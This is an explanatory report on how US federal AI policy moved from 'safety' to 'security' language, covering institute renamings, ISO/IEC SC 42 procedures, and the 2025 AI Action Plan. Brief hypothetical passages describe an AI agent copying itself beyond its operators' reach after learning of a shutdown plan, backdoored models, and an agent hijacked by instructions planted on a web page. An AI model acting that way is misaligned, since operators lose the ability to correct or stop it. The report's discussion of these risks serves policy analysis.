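# The United States turn from AI safety to AI security language in standards work

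## Who speaks for the United States in international AI standards bodies?

In 2025 the United States government began describing its work on advanced artificial intelligence as "security", "standards" and "innovation" instead of "safety". The most visible sign was the renaming of the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and standards, and it does not regulate.

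The effect of the new language is harder to trace abroad, where the United States works on AI in both technical standards bodies and diplomatic ones. Officials can order an agency to change its vocabulary, but in the main international committee for AI standards, the people who speak for the United States mostly work for companies, and a private organisation casts the American vote. Whether the new language changed what US delegations press for depends first on who the delegates are and how a topic gets into a standard.

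### Standards, guidelines and regulations

A regulation is a rule that a legislature or an agency imposes and can enforce. A guideline is advice that an agency publishes on its own authority. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), first issued in 2023, is a guideline. NIST consulted widely but decided the contents itself, and no federal rule requires companies in general to follow it. A consensus standard, by ISO's definition in NIST's March 2026 presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape*, is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. The best-known example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, on how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses.

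A consensus standard is voluntary until a contract or law gives it force. A bank can require ISO/IEC 42001 certification in its contract for an AI product, which obliges the supplier to comply. Governments can set similar conditions when they buy, and the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use consensus standards in their own work where practical. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a European standard recognised by the Commission for that purpose is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, and the committees that write European standards may adopt ISO/IEC texts.

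International standards have a special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, as ISO/IEC (2026) point out in the *Directives, Part 1*, the rulebook for their committees. Broadly, the agreement obliges governments to base technical regulations on these standards unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a company persuades a standards committee to adopt its position, that position may therefore appear years later in a tender or a statute.

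### How SC 42 makes a standard

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish standards for almost every technology. Their members are national bodies, and the US member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation. ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) classes both ISO and IEC as non-treaty, non-governmental organisations. The two share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, which has had a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), since 2017. More than 50 national bodies take part in SC 42, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

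Each country has one vote. A national body can join as a participating member (P-member), which must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which receives the papers and may comment. The United States is a P-member. Working groups draft the standards, on subjects such as terminology, data and trustworthiness. P-members appoint the experts in these groups, but under the directives each expert acts "in a personal capacity" and does not represent the country that appointed them.

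The current edition of the directives took effect on 5 October 2026, according to the timetable in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026). It replaces the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1 with a single procedure. A proposal may start with a preliminary stage of up to two years, in which members study a subject that is not yet ready for standardization. A standard then passes through six stages.

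| Stage | Text | What happens | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote, normally for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, and at least five of those in favour commit experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write the text in a working group | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus of the P-members, in the chair's judgement |
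| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national bodies may vote, for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | All national bodies may vote, for 6 weeks | The same double test |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC staff correct and publish the text within 6 weeks | None |

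The chair can skip the committee stage if the working group already agrees, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Abstentions and "no" votes without reasons do not count in any of these votes. A national body has to justify a vote against a proposal and add technical comments to a vote against a draft.

The voting rules make it hard for any country to act alone. To start a project, the United States needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from several other countries. It also needs other countries to block a draft. If 36 P-members vote and nobody else does, ten must vote against it. NIST's presentation lists "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work" among the ways to take part in AI standards.

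The directives set time limits but give no usual duration. The voting and comment periods in the table add up to at least 38 weeks if a text goes through every stage at the normal pace, not counting the time needed to draft the text and answer comments. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though this limit can be extended once by up to 12 months. They also cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before that limit.

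This timescale matters for dating any change in American behaviour. A standard published in 2026 may well have been proposed in 2023, when officials in Washington still spoke of safety. Under the present limits, a project that members accepted in the summer of 2025 could still be awaiting its final ballot in the summer of 2028. A change of policy therefore appears much sooner in new proposals, and in national bodies' comments and votes on drafts, than in published standards.

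The United States holds both offices that run SC 42. ANSI provides the secretariat, which manages the documents, meetings and deadlines. Wael William Diab has chaired the committee since 2017, and his term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO. Diab is a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, the American research subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei.

These offices bring a country limited advantage. ISO/IEC require the chair and secretariat to act "in a purely international capacity", and the chair has no vote and cannot serve as a delegate in the same committee. The chair does have discretion, because the committee's leadership alone decides whether a draft has reached consensus, which means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. A persistent objector can demand a hearing and can appeal, but has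 no veto.

### The path of an American position

An engineer at an American company or a scientist at NIST who wants an international standard on testing AI agents has to go through INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, to reach SC 42. INCITS operates under a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council. One of its technical committees, INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, is the US technical advisory group for SC 42, which works out American positions and nominates American experts. INCITS set out the procedure in its 2021 *Organization, Policies and Procedures*. It later announced a draft revision, open for comment until 2 January 2026, so some details may have changed since.

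The engineer first needs the support of the technical committee. If the committee backs the proposal, the INCITS secretariat puts it to a ballot of the INCITS Executive Board, which sits above all the technical committees. A proposal that grows out of an existing INCITS project can skip this ballot. ANSI then submits the proposal to SC 42 on behalf of the United States, and the P-members vote on it. The proposer also nominates a project leader, so the engineer may lead the project, but as a neutral officer rather than an advocate for the United States.

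How the United States takes a position on a draft standard depends on the draft's stage. For a committee draft, the technical committee gathers comments, tries to reconcile them, and sends the result through the secretariat and ANSI. For the draft International Standard and the final draft, the committee can only recommend a position. The Executive Board votes on that recommendation, and ANSI casts the US vote. ANSI accredits the advisory groups and requires them to be open and balanced, but leaves the technical debate to them.

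An American expert in an SC 42 working group may also send a paper directly to the group, if the group allows such papers and the paper is labeled "Individual Expert Contribution". Neither the technical committee nor the board has to approve it. A topic can therefore enter a draft at the suggestion of one person from one company, even when the United States has no position on it. Such a paper shows what the expert wanted, but only a document that has come through INCITS and ANSI commits the United States.

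INCITS by default adopts the ISO/IEC standards in its field word for word as American National Standards, so a standard that passes with American support usually becomes an American standard too.

### Companies, agencies and NIST

ANSI opens the advisory groups to American companies and organisations, US branches of foreign firms, federal, state and local government bodies, and individual citizens and permanent residents. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists about forty members as of April 2024. Most are companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, Amazon Web Services and Futurewei, as well as John Deere and Visa. Five are federal bodies: NIST, the National Security Agency, the Food and Drug Administration, and the Departments of State and Homeland Security. The list also includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival,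 so at least one member focused on the concerns behind the word "safety".

Companies also held the leadership posts. In May 2024 the committee's four officers came from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft, according to INCITS's *AI*. The Executive Board, which must approve the most important American votes, had a chair from Microsoft, Laura Lindsay, and a vice chair from Amazon Web Services, according to INCITS's *EB*. Both lists are now more than two years old, so the officers may have changed. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) names Lindsay as the next chair of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee.

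NIST has a modest formal role, and its presentation describes government agencies in the American system as "one set of stakeholders among many". Its influence comes from doing the measurement research that must precede a good standard, lending experts to the committees, and helping companies use the finished standards. Its staff contribute to SC 42 projects that range from terminology to the testing of AI systems. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) coordinates the work of all federal agencies on AI standards. It also collects views from companies and others, forms a NIST position, and argues for it in the committees.

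ITL is a separate part of NIST from CAISI, the center that was renamed in June 2025. According to NIST, CAISI tests American and foreign models, makes voluntary agreements with the developers of the most capable ones, and works on best practices for AI security. NIST lists leadership in international standards among ITL's tasks. The renaming therefore did not in itself affect the office that carries federal views into SC 42. Senior officials can instruct ITL to follow a new policy, and its experts will presumably do so. But the policy will shape the American vote only if the committee, which is full of companies with their own interests, also supports it.

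### Where officials speak for the country

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also writes technical standards, but it is founded on a treaty, and governments represent its member states. The State Department leads the US delegations there and in the UN itself. Companies can take part in the ITU's technical work and may send people to join the US delegation, but the government decides the national position, and those who speak for the United States must follow its instructions.

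The same holds for the network of government bodies that test AI models. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but it dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

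America's AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 programme, gives State and Commerce the lead in using the American position in "international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies" to argue for the administration's approach to AI governance, in a passage that NIST quotes. The two departments can do this through their own delegates in the UN and the ITU, but in SC 42 they hold a few seats on a committee and have to persuade the other members. A change in official language will therefore probably appear sooner and more clearly in diplomacy than in ISO and IEC ballots, where it may not appear at all.

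### Safety, security and frontier risk

Safety and security overlap in meaning, and people in the field use both words loosely. Safety, in the broad sense, is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether it comes from a malicious user, a faulty design, or a system that pursues something its makers never intended. Security is protection against someone who means to do harm. In American policy, it can mean protecting the AI system, which an attacker may try to steal, corrupt or hijack, or protecting the nation, which a hostile state or a terrorist may attack with the help of AI. NIST uses both senses in its short list of what CAISI does, which includes best practices for "AI security" and "national security testing on cyber and chem bio risks".

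By these definitions, much security work is safety work under a narrower name, and a new label need not change what anyone does. For example, in November 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, it announced a task force on the risks of AI for national security. ANSI lists its subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among others. The word "security" in an American document from 2025 or 2026 is therefore poor evidence by itself that the topics have changed. To tell whether they have, one has to look at which risks the document covers.

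The most important risks here are frontier risks, meaning severe harm that could come from the most capable AI models. They fall into three groups based on how the harm arises.

In misuse, a person uses a model to do harm. For example, someone with no training in biology might get step-by-step help from a model in growing a dangerous virus.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might copy itself to machines the company cannot reach after learning of a plan to shut it down.

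The third group covers accidents and wider social harm, where nobody intends the damage and no system has escaped its operators' control. For example, a model that balances the load on an electricity grid might misread a rare fault and black out a region.

A real case can fit more than one of these categories. If an attacker takes over someone else's AI agent by planting instructions on a web page, the operators have lost control of it, at least for a while. The case still counts as misuse because a person set out to do the harm.

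## How did the United States move from "safety" to "security" in 2025?

The AI Safety Institute's remit covered misuse, loss of control and wider social harm. Its testing was narrower, and by the end of 2024 most of it already concerned national security. This difference matters for judging the 2025 changes, because officials can rewrite an agency's remit without changing its tests.

### The AI Safety Institute's mandate

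On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the main American AI policy document of the time. Biden told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models and required developers of the most powerful ones to report their safety tests to the government. The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined partly by the harm they might do, including both misuse and loss of control. Its three examples were helping people without expertise to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

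Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute two days later in London, while visiting for the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST. Biden's order had not mentioned an institute, and Congress never passed a law establishing one, although members introduced bills in 2024. The institute therefore existed by decision of the Commerce Secretary, and a later secretary could rename it and change its tasks without Congress's approval.

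At the launch, Commerce asked the institute to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. The institute's strategy followed in May 2024. *Vision, Mission, and Strategic Goals* starts from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support institutions and coordination in the field. In practice this meant testing advanced models for potential and emerging risks, writing guidelines on how to evaluate and reduce those risks, and doing technical research. The institute described its field as the whole range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights.

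The US AI Safety Institute had no power to compel anyone. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. It then worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, mainly for their abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The institute's most substantial guidance, which reached a second public draft in January 2025, covered managing the risk that people misuse such models.

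Biden tied the institute more closely to national security in a memorandum of 24 October 2024. The memorandum made it the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing, and told it to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Autonomous malicious behaviour is a form of loss of control, or close to it, so the White House treated that risk as a matter of national security in 2024.

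On 20 November 2024, the institute announced a national security task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chaired. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including its cybersecurity agency), and the National Institutes of Health. They were to pool expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers.

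TRAINS gave the institute access to weapons expertise that NIST mostly lacked. Few of NIST's measurement scientists know how to build a nuclear weapon or are cleared to discuss it, but the Energy Department's laboratories employ people with both the knowledge and the clearance. Whether or not its name included "safety," a civilian institute needed their help to test whether a model gave away dangerous weapons knowledge.

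### The first weeks of the new administration

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, in an order that rescinded many of Biden's actions (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The revocation ended both the duty to report safety tests and the official definition that had listed the evasion of human control among the dangers of advanced models.

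Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It set a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and called for AI systems free from ideological bias. Section 5, reproduced in Counsel Stack's edition of the US Code, started a review of all agency actions under Biden's order and told officials to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Trump also asked for the plan that became the AI Action Plan.

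Neither order abolished the institute, and "security" had not yet replaced "safety". National security was one goal among several, and the stronger language concerned dominance and bias. But the review put much of the institute's work in doubt because NIST had written several of its guidelines on Biden's instructions. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts under the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

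### Paris, London and the word "safety"

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the third in the series of summits that had begun at Bletchley Park, with India as co-chair. The hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs and public uses of AI. The word "safety" was therefore gone from the title before the American delegation arrived. Axios reports that the AI Safety Institute "was left out" of that delegation.

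On the second day, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". His main points were that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI should be free of ideological bias, and that the technology should create jobs for American workers. He criticised European rules on online content and data protection by name.

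Vance also discussed security in the speech, as a matter of protection from foreign governments. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and warned other governments that buying technology from authoritarian states would let those states into their information infrastructure. He said nothing comparable about models that might escape their operators' control.

About sixty countries and organisations, including China, India and the European Union, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The American government did not explain its objections in comparable detail, so Vance's speech is the best evidence of what they were.

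The declaration that the United States refused to sign contained hardly any commitments on frontier risk, so the refusal should not be read as a rejection of them. The signatories wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but they said more about access, labour, energy use and market concentration. The United States and other governments had gone much further when they signed the Bletchley declaration of 2023, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control.

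Britain renamed its own institute within days. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle insisted the institute's work would not change.

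The British institute kept its initials, most of its staff and its research on loss of control. In 2025 it also started a fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A government can therefore adopt the word "security" and still study systems that act against their operators. The British did narrow their work on bias and speech, and the Americans were about to do the same.

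### New terms for research partners

The first reported change to the wording of the institute's own documents came in March 2025. More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations belonged to its research consortium, each under a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST. Will Knight reported in *Wired* on 14 March that NIST had sent these members a revised agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of members, and had added a request to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", in order to promote human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

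Knight also found that the new agreement no longer encouraged members to work on identifying and correcting models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin, although Commerce had made authenticating content one of the institute's first tasks. One working group was now to develop testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI.

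The new terms "ideological bias," "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" all appear in Trump's January order, and NIST evidently copied them into a contract within weeks. This is one of the few cases in the shift from safety to security where a presidential phrase can be traced into a working document that quickly.

The revised agreement is weaker evidence about frontier risk. It set out what NIST wanted from its partners, and nothing in the report suggests that NIST forbade anyone to study a risk. The topics Knight could show had been removed, discrimination and synthetic content, are among the wider social harms. A laboratory that tested whether models could help with bioweapons in February 2025 could have continued in April under the new terms, though it might have described the work differently.

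### The statement of 3 June 2025

On 29 May 2025, five days before the announcement, Axios reported that the institute would become the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership". If that was right, Commerce officials were still ready to keep "safety" in the name and dropped the word in the final days.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the center's former name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer be limited in this way. In the next sentence, he said the center would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". He evidently objected to rules but not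 to testing.

The center stayed within NIST and became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, a role similar to the one Biden's memorandum had given the institute in October 2024. Commerce then listed six tasks. These are in the first six rows of the table below, and the last three rows show parts of the old mandate that have no counterpart in the list.

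| Task of CAISI, June 2025 | Mandate of the AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines and best practices on the security of AI systems; help industry develop voluntary standards | Write guidelines on evaluating models and reducing their risks; help develop standards for safety, security and testing | Kept, but narrowed from safety to security |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Make voluntary agreements with developers; test models before and after release for a range of risks | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
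| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | No stated task | Added |
| Look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems | No stated task aimed at foreign systems | Added |
| Develop and run tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Chair the TRAINS taskforce, with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health | Kept, with some different partners named |
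| Represent US interests against foreign regulation; help secure American dominance of international AI standards | Coordinate work on AI safety with other governments | International role kept, aim replaced |
| None | Advance the science of AI safety, including research on emerging risks | Dropped as a stated aim |
| None | Help develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Dropped |
| None | Consider risks to individual rights | Dropped |

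The center kept its core technical work of making voluntary agreements, testing models and writing guidance, and it still relied on the same security departments. Commerce did not name TRAINS but described much the same arrangement. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

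Most of the additions concern foreign countries. The institute had treated a dangerous capability as dangerous no matter who built the model. The center would also compare American and adversary models as competitors and examine foreign ones for hidden functions. Commerce asked it to look in adversaries' systems for backdoors, which are behaviours that a developer plants in a model and a secret signal can trigger, and for "other covert, malicious behavior." The tests for this overlap with those for loss of control, since both look for a model that behaves well until certain conditions are met. But testing only Chinese models will not show whether an American model does the same thing without its developer intending it.

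In the task on testing, which matters most for frontier risk, Commerce told the center to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three examples concern misuse. They omit the autonomous malicious behaviour and automated development of dangerous models that were in Biden's memorandum of the previous October. They also omit nuclear and radiological weapons, which TRAINS had covered, although the Energy Department remained a partner.

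Commerce did not define "demonstrable". It may mean a risk that an evaluator can measure today, for example by checking whether a model helps a novice through the steps of making a nerve agent. Loss of control could then qualify, because a tester can give an AI agent a task, tell it about a plan to shut it down, and watch whether it interferes. A stricter reader might count only harms that people have already suffered or attempted, which would have excluded loss of control in June 2025. Either way, the words "such as" leave the list of risks open. The statement dropped loss of control as a named subject but left work on it optional.

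The last of the six tasks bears directly on delegations abroad. The center was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The AI Safety Institute had sought agreement with its foreign partners on how to test models. The same staff might still agree on tests with the same partners, but the center that succeeded it had orders to defend American companies' freedom to sell.

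Neither phrase names a risk. An official who opposes foreign regulation may still want a rigorous international standard on testing for bioweapons, perhaps because a voluntary standard offers other governments an alternative to a law. The same official may resist a standard on loss of control if a foreign regulator is likely to make it a legal requirement. The instruction fits both positions because it directs American officials to judge proposals by their cost to American companies and their effect on American influence, without specifying which subjects standards should cover.

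"Dominance" also overstates what the center could do, because Commerce gave it no authority over the American vote in SC 42. The center could offer ITL test methods and technical experts, and hope that American companies and other countries would use them.

### Testing returns to the president's desk

The AI Action Plan gave the center more work, but its leadership was unstable. Commerce hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and a successor resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The head of NIST then took over as acting director. The center's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

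In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order directed NIST and several security and economic agencies to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government, and it created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service compares some of the order's tasks to those in Biden's revoked order, and describes the aim as more voluntary national security oversight without licensing or approval before release.

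Trump's approach only partly resembles Biden's, since Biden required certain developers to report and Trump invited them to. When Trump revoked Biden's order, which had "safe" in its title, he removed a legal duty and the language of safety, but he did not end the government's interest in the models. Seventeen months later, the White House again wanted to know what the most capable models could do, and it cited the danger to national security as the reason.

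### "Super intelligence" and the third name

The next change in vocabulary was to the name of the technology. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made AI sound fake, as Ana-Maria Stanciuc recounts in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Within about a week of the speech, the term became federal policy through a White House order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September.

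Trump directed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes a passage that also requires officials to "not acknowledge" the words "artificial intelligence" in "any applicable setting". The rule covers official letters, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It does not apply to earlier regulations, existing contracts and grants, or archives.

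In the order, "super intelligence" means what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, defined as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A junk mail filter fits this definition. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and many of them worry about loss of control because such a system might be hard to stop. Readers therefore cannot assume that a writer who uses the word in an American document of late 2026 is discussing that danger.

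The legal definitions stay the same for now, according to the lawyer Jennifer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress, a period that ended on 28 November. Compliance has been uneven. Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

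NIST's main web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last modified on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. It still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The order does not bind ANSI or INCITS, and it cannot change the terms that ISO and IEC members have agreed on. A NIST scientist who writes to an American advisory group about an international standard may therefore have to use one word in the covering letter and another in the proposed text.

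The center's third name followed from the order, but NIST does not seem to have announced a date for it. On 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it the "recently renamed" Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Since the order dates from 29 September, the name almost certainly changed in the four weeks between. Besides replacing "AI" with "SI", someone at Commerce or NIST moved "innovation" ahead of "standards", and the initials remain close to the old ones.

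There is little sign that the mandate changed too. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* introduces the center with almost the same sentence the Commerce Department used in June 2025, but replaces "commercial AI systems" with "commercial SI systems". The list of tasks begins with the same work on guidelines. Press accounts of the September order mention no new duty for the center.

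One research agreement has outlasted both earlier names. Scale AI announced a partnership with the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. The partnership's first product, a test of how models handle chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful ends, came out in October 2026 under the name CAISSI. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. A month later the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is what a model helps a person do beyond what that person could do alone, and evaluators had been measuring it since the days of the AI Safety Institute.

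Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally, according to a story ABC News published on 8 November 2026. This change is less visible than the new name but may matter more. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the connection to bring the center more influence and money. By then the center had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August, before the center was ordered to use the term "super intelligence".

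## What did the AI Action Plan tell NIST to do?

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the Commerce Department renamed the center. It recommends more than 90 policy actions for federal agencies under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, includes the text of the pillars in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The word "safety" occurs only once in that text, in "safety-critical".

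A recommended action has less force than an executive order. The plan itself provides no money and sets no deadlines for NIST. NIST still treats the recommendations as assignments and cites them to explain much of its recent work on AI.

### Counting the tasks

NIST (2026) told its advisory committee on 27 March 2026 that the plan names the agency directly in "over 25" actions. The next slide quotes only ten, but the two figures count different things and both are defensible.

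The larger figure, 26, counts every action in the plan that mentions NIST or the center. Fourteen of them mention NIST, and the other twelve mention only the center. One instruction, to build and maintain national security evaluations, appears twice in identical words and is counted twice. In many of the 26, another department leads and NIST or the center only helps.

The slide shows a selection of ten tasks, which NIST matched to its own programmes in testing, guidelines and outreach. It leaves out some tasks that NIST leads, such as the one on incident response, so ten is not a count of NIST's main duties.

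Sorted by subject, most of the 26 actions fall into four groups. A fifth group, on international advocacy, concerns NIST's work without naming it.

| Subject | Actions naming NIST or the center | What the White House asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the AI RMF | 1 | Remove references to certain topics |
| Building evaluations | 7 | Guidelines for federal agencies, measurement research, regular meetings, a research consortium, projects in fields such as healthcare and energy, a deepfake benchmark |
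| Testing frontier models | 6 | Tests of American and foreign models for national security risks, a study of Chinese models' political bias, intelligence on foreign projects |
| Securing AI systems and data centers | 7 | Data center standards, incident response, protection of developers from theft, sharing of threat information |
| International advocacy | 0 | Argue for the American approach to AI governance; State and Commerce lead |

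Two of the remaining five actions concern research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The others deal with recruitment, automated laboratories and a financial market for computing power.

### The AI RMF revision

The White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". This instruction appears under a heading on free speech and American values, next to an instruction that federal agencies should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The stated worry is that official guidance might push developers towards a political agenda. The passage does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or systems that escape control.

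NIST does not seem to have published a revised framework by early December 2026. In March it listed the revision among its future work. In August the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that a new version was in progress, partly because of the plan's instruction. A table of AI controls in Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), last checked on 10 November, also uses the old version, though one outside page is weak evidence.

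The deletions have therefore changed nothing so far, but the old text suggests what they could affect. The clearest candidate for deletion is the recommendation that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. The framework's summary also mentions harm to the environment and the planet, and lists "sustainability" as a core concept of responsible AI. An editor might cut these words as references to climate change, or keep them because their meaning is much broader.

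According to the framework, a trustworthy AI system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The instruction could weaken the fairness requirement if NIST reads it broadly. It does not affect the safety requirement, because NIST could delete every mention of the listed topics and still advise companies to test whether their systems are dangerous.

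The White House named only the framework, so it is also unclear whether the instruction covers NIST's July 2024 companion profile on generative AI, which discusses false information and environmental effects at more length than the framework does. NIST has meanwhile kept building on the 2023 text. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

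The revision may have only a small effect abroad. NIST adapted the framework's definition of an AI system from an OECD recommendation and an ISO/IEC standard, and took its definitions of social responsibility and sustainability from ISO documents. NIST can delete the borrowed passages from its own guidance but not from the ISO texts, and the instruction gives American experts no technical grounds for seeking the same cuts in committee.

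### Evaluations and the renamed consortium

In the plan, "evaluation" means testing how well and how reliably an AI system works, as well as whether it is dangerous. The White House wanted guidelines that would let federal agencies test systems for their own purposes, and asked NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity in particular industries. By March 2026, NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity and arranging discussions on what holds back adoption in healthcare, education and finance. NIST also planned to release a first set of tools and data for checking deepfake detectors in September 2026.

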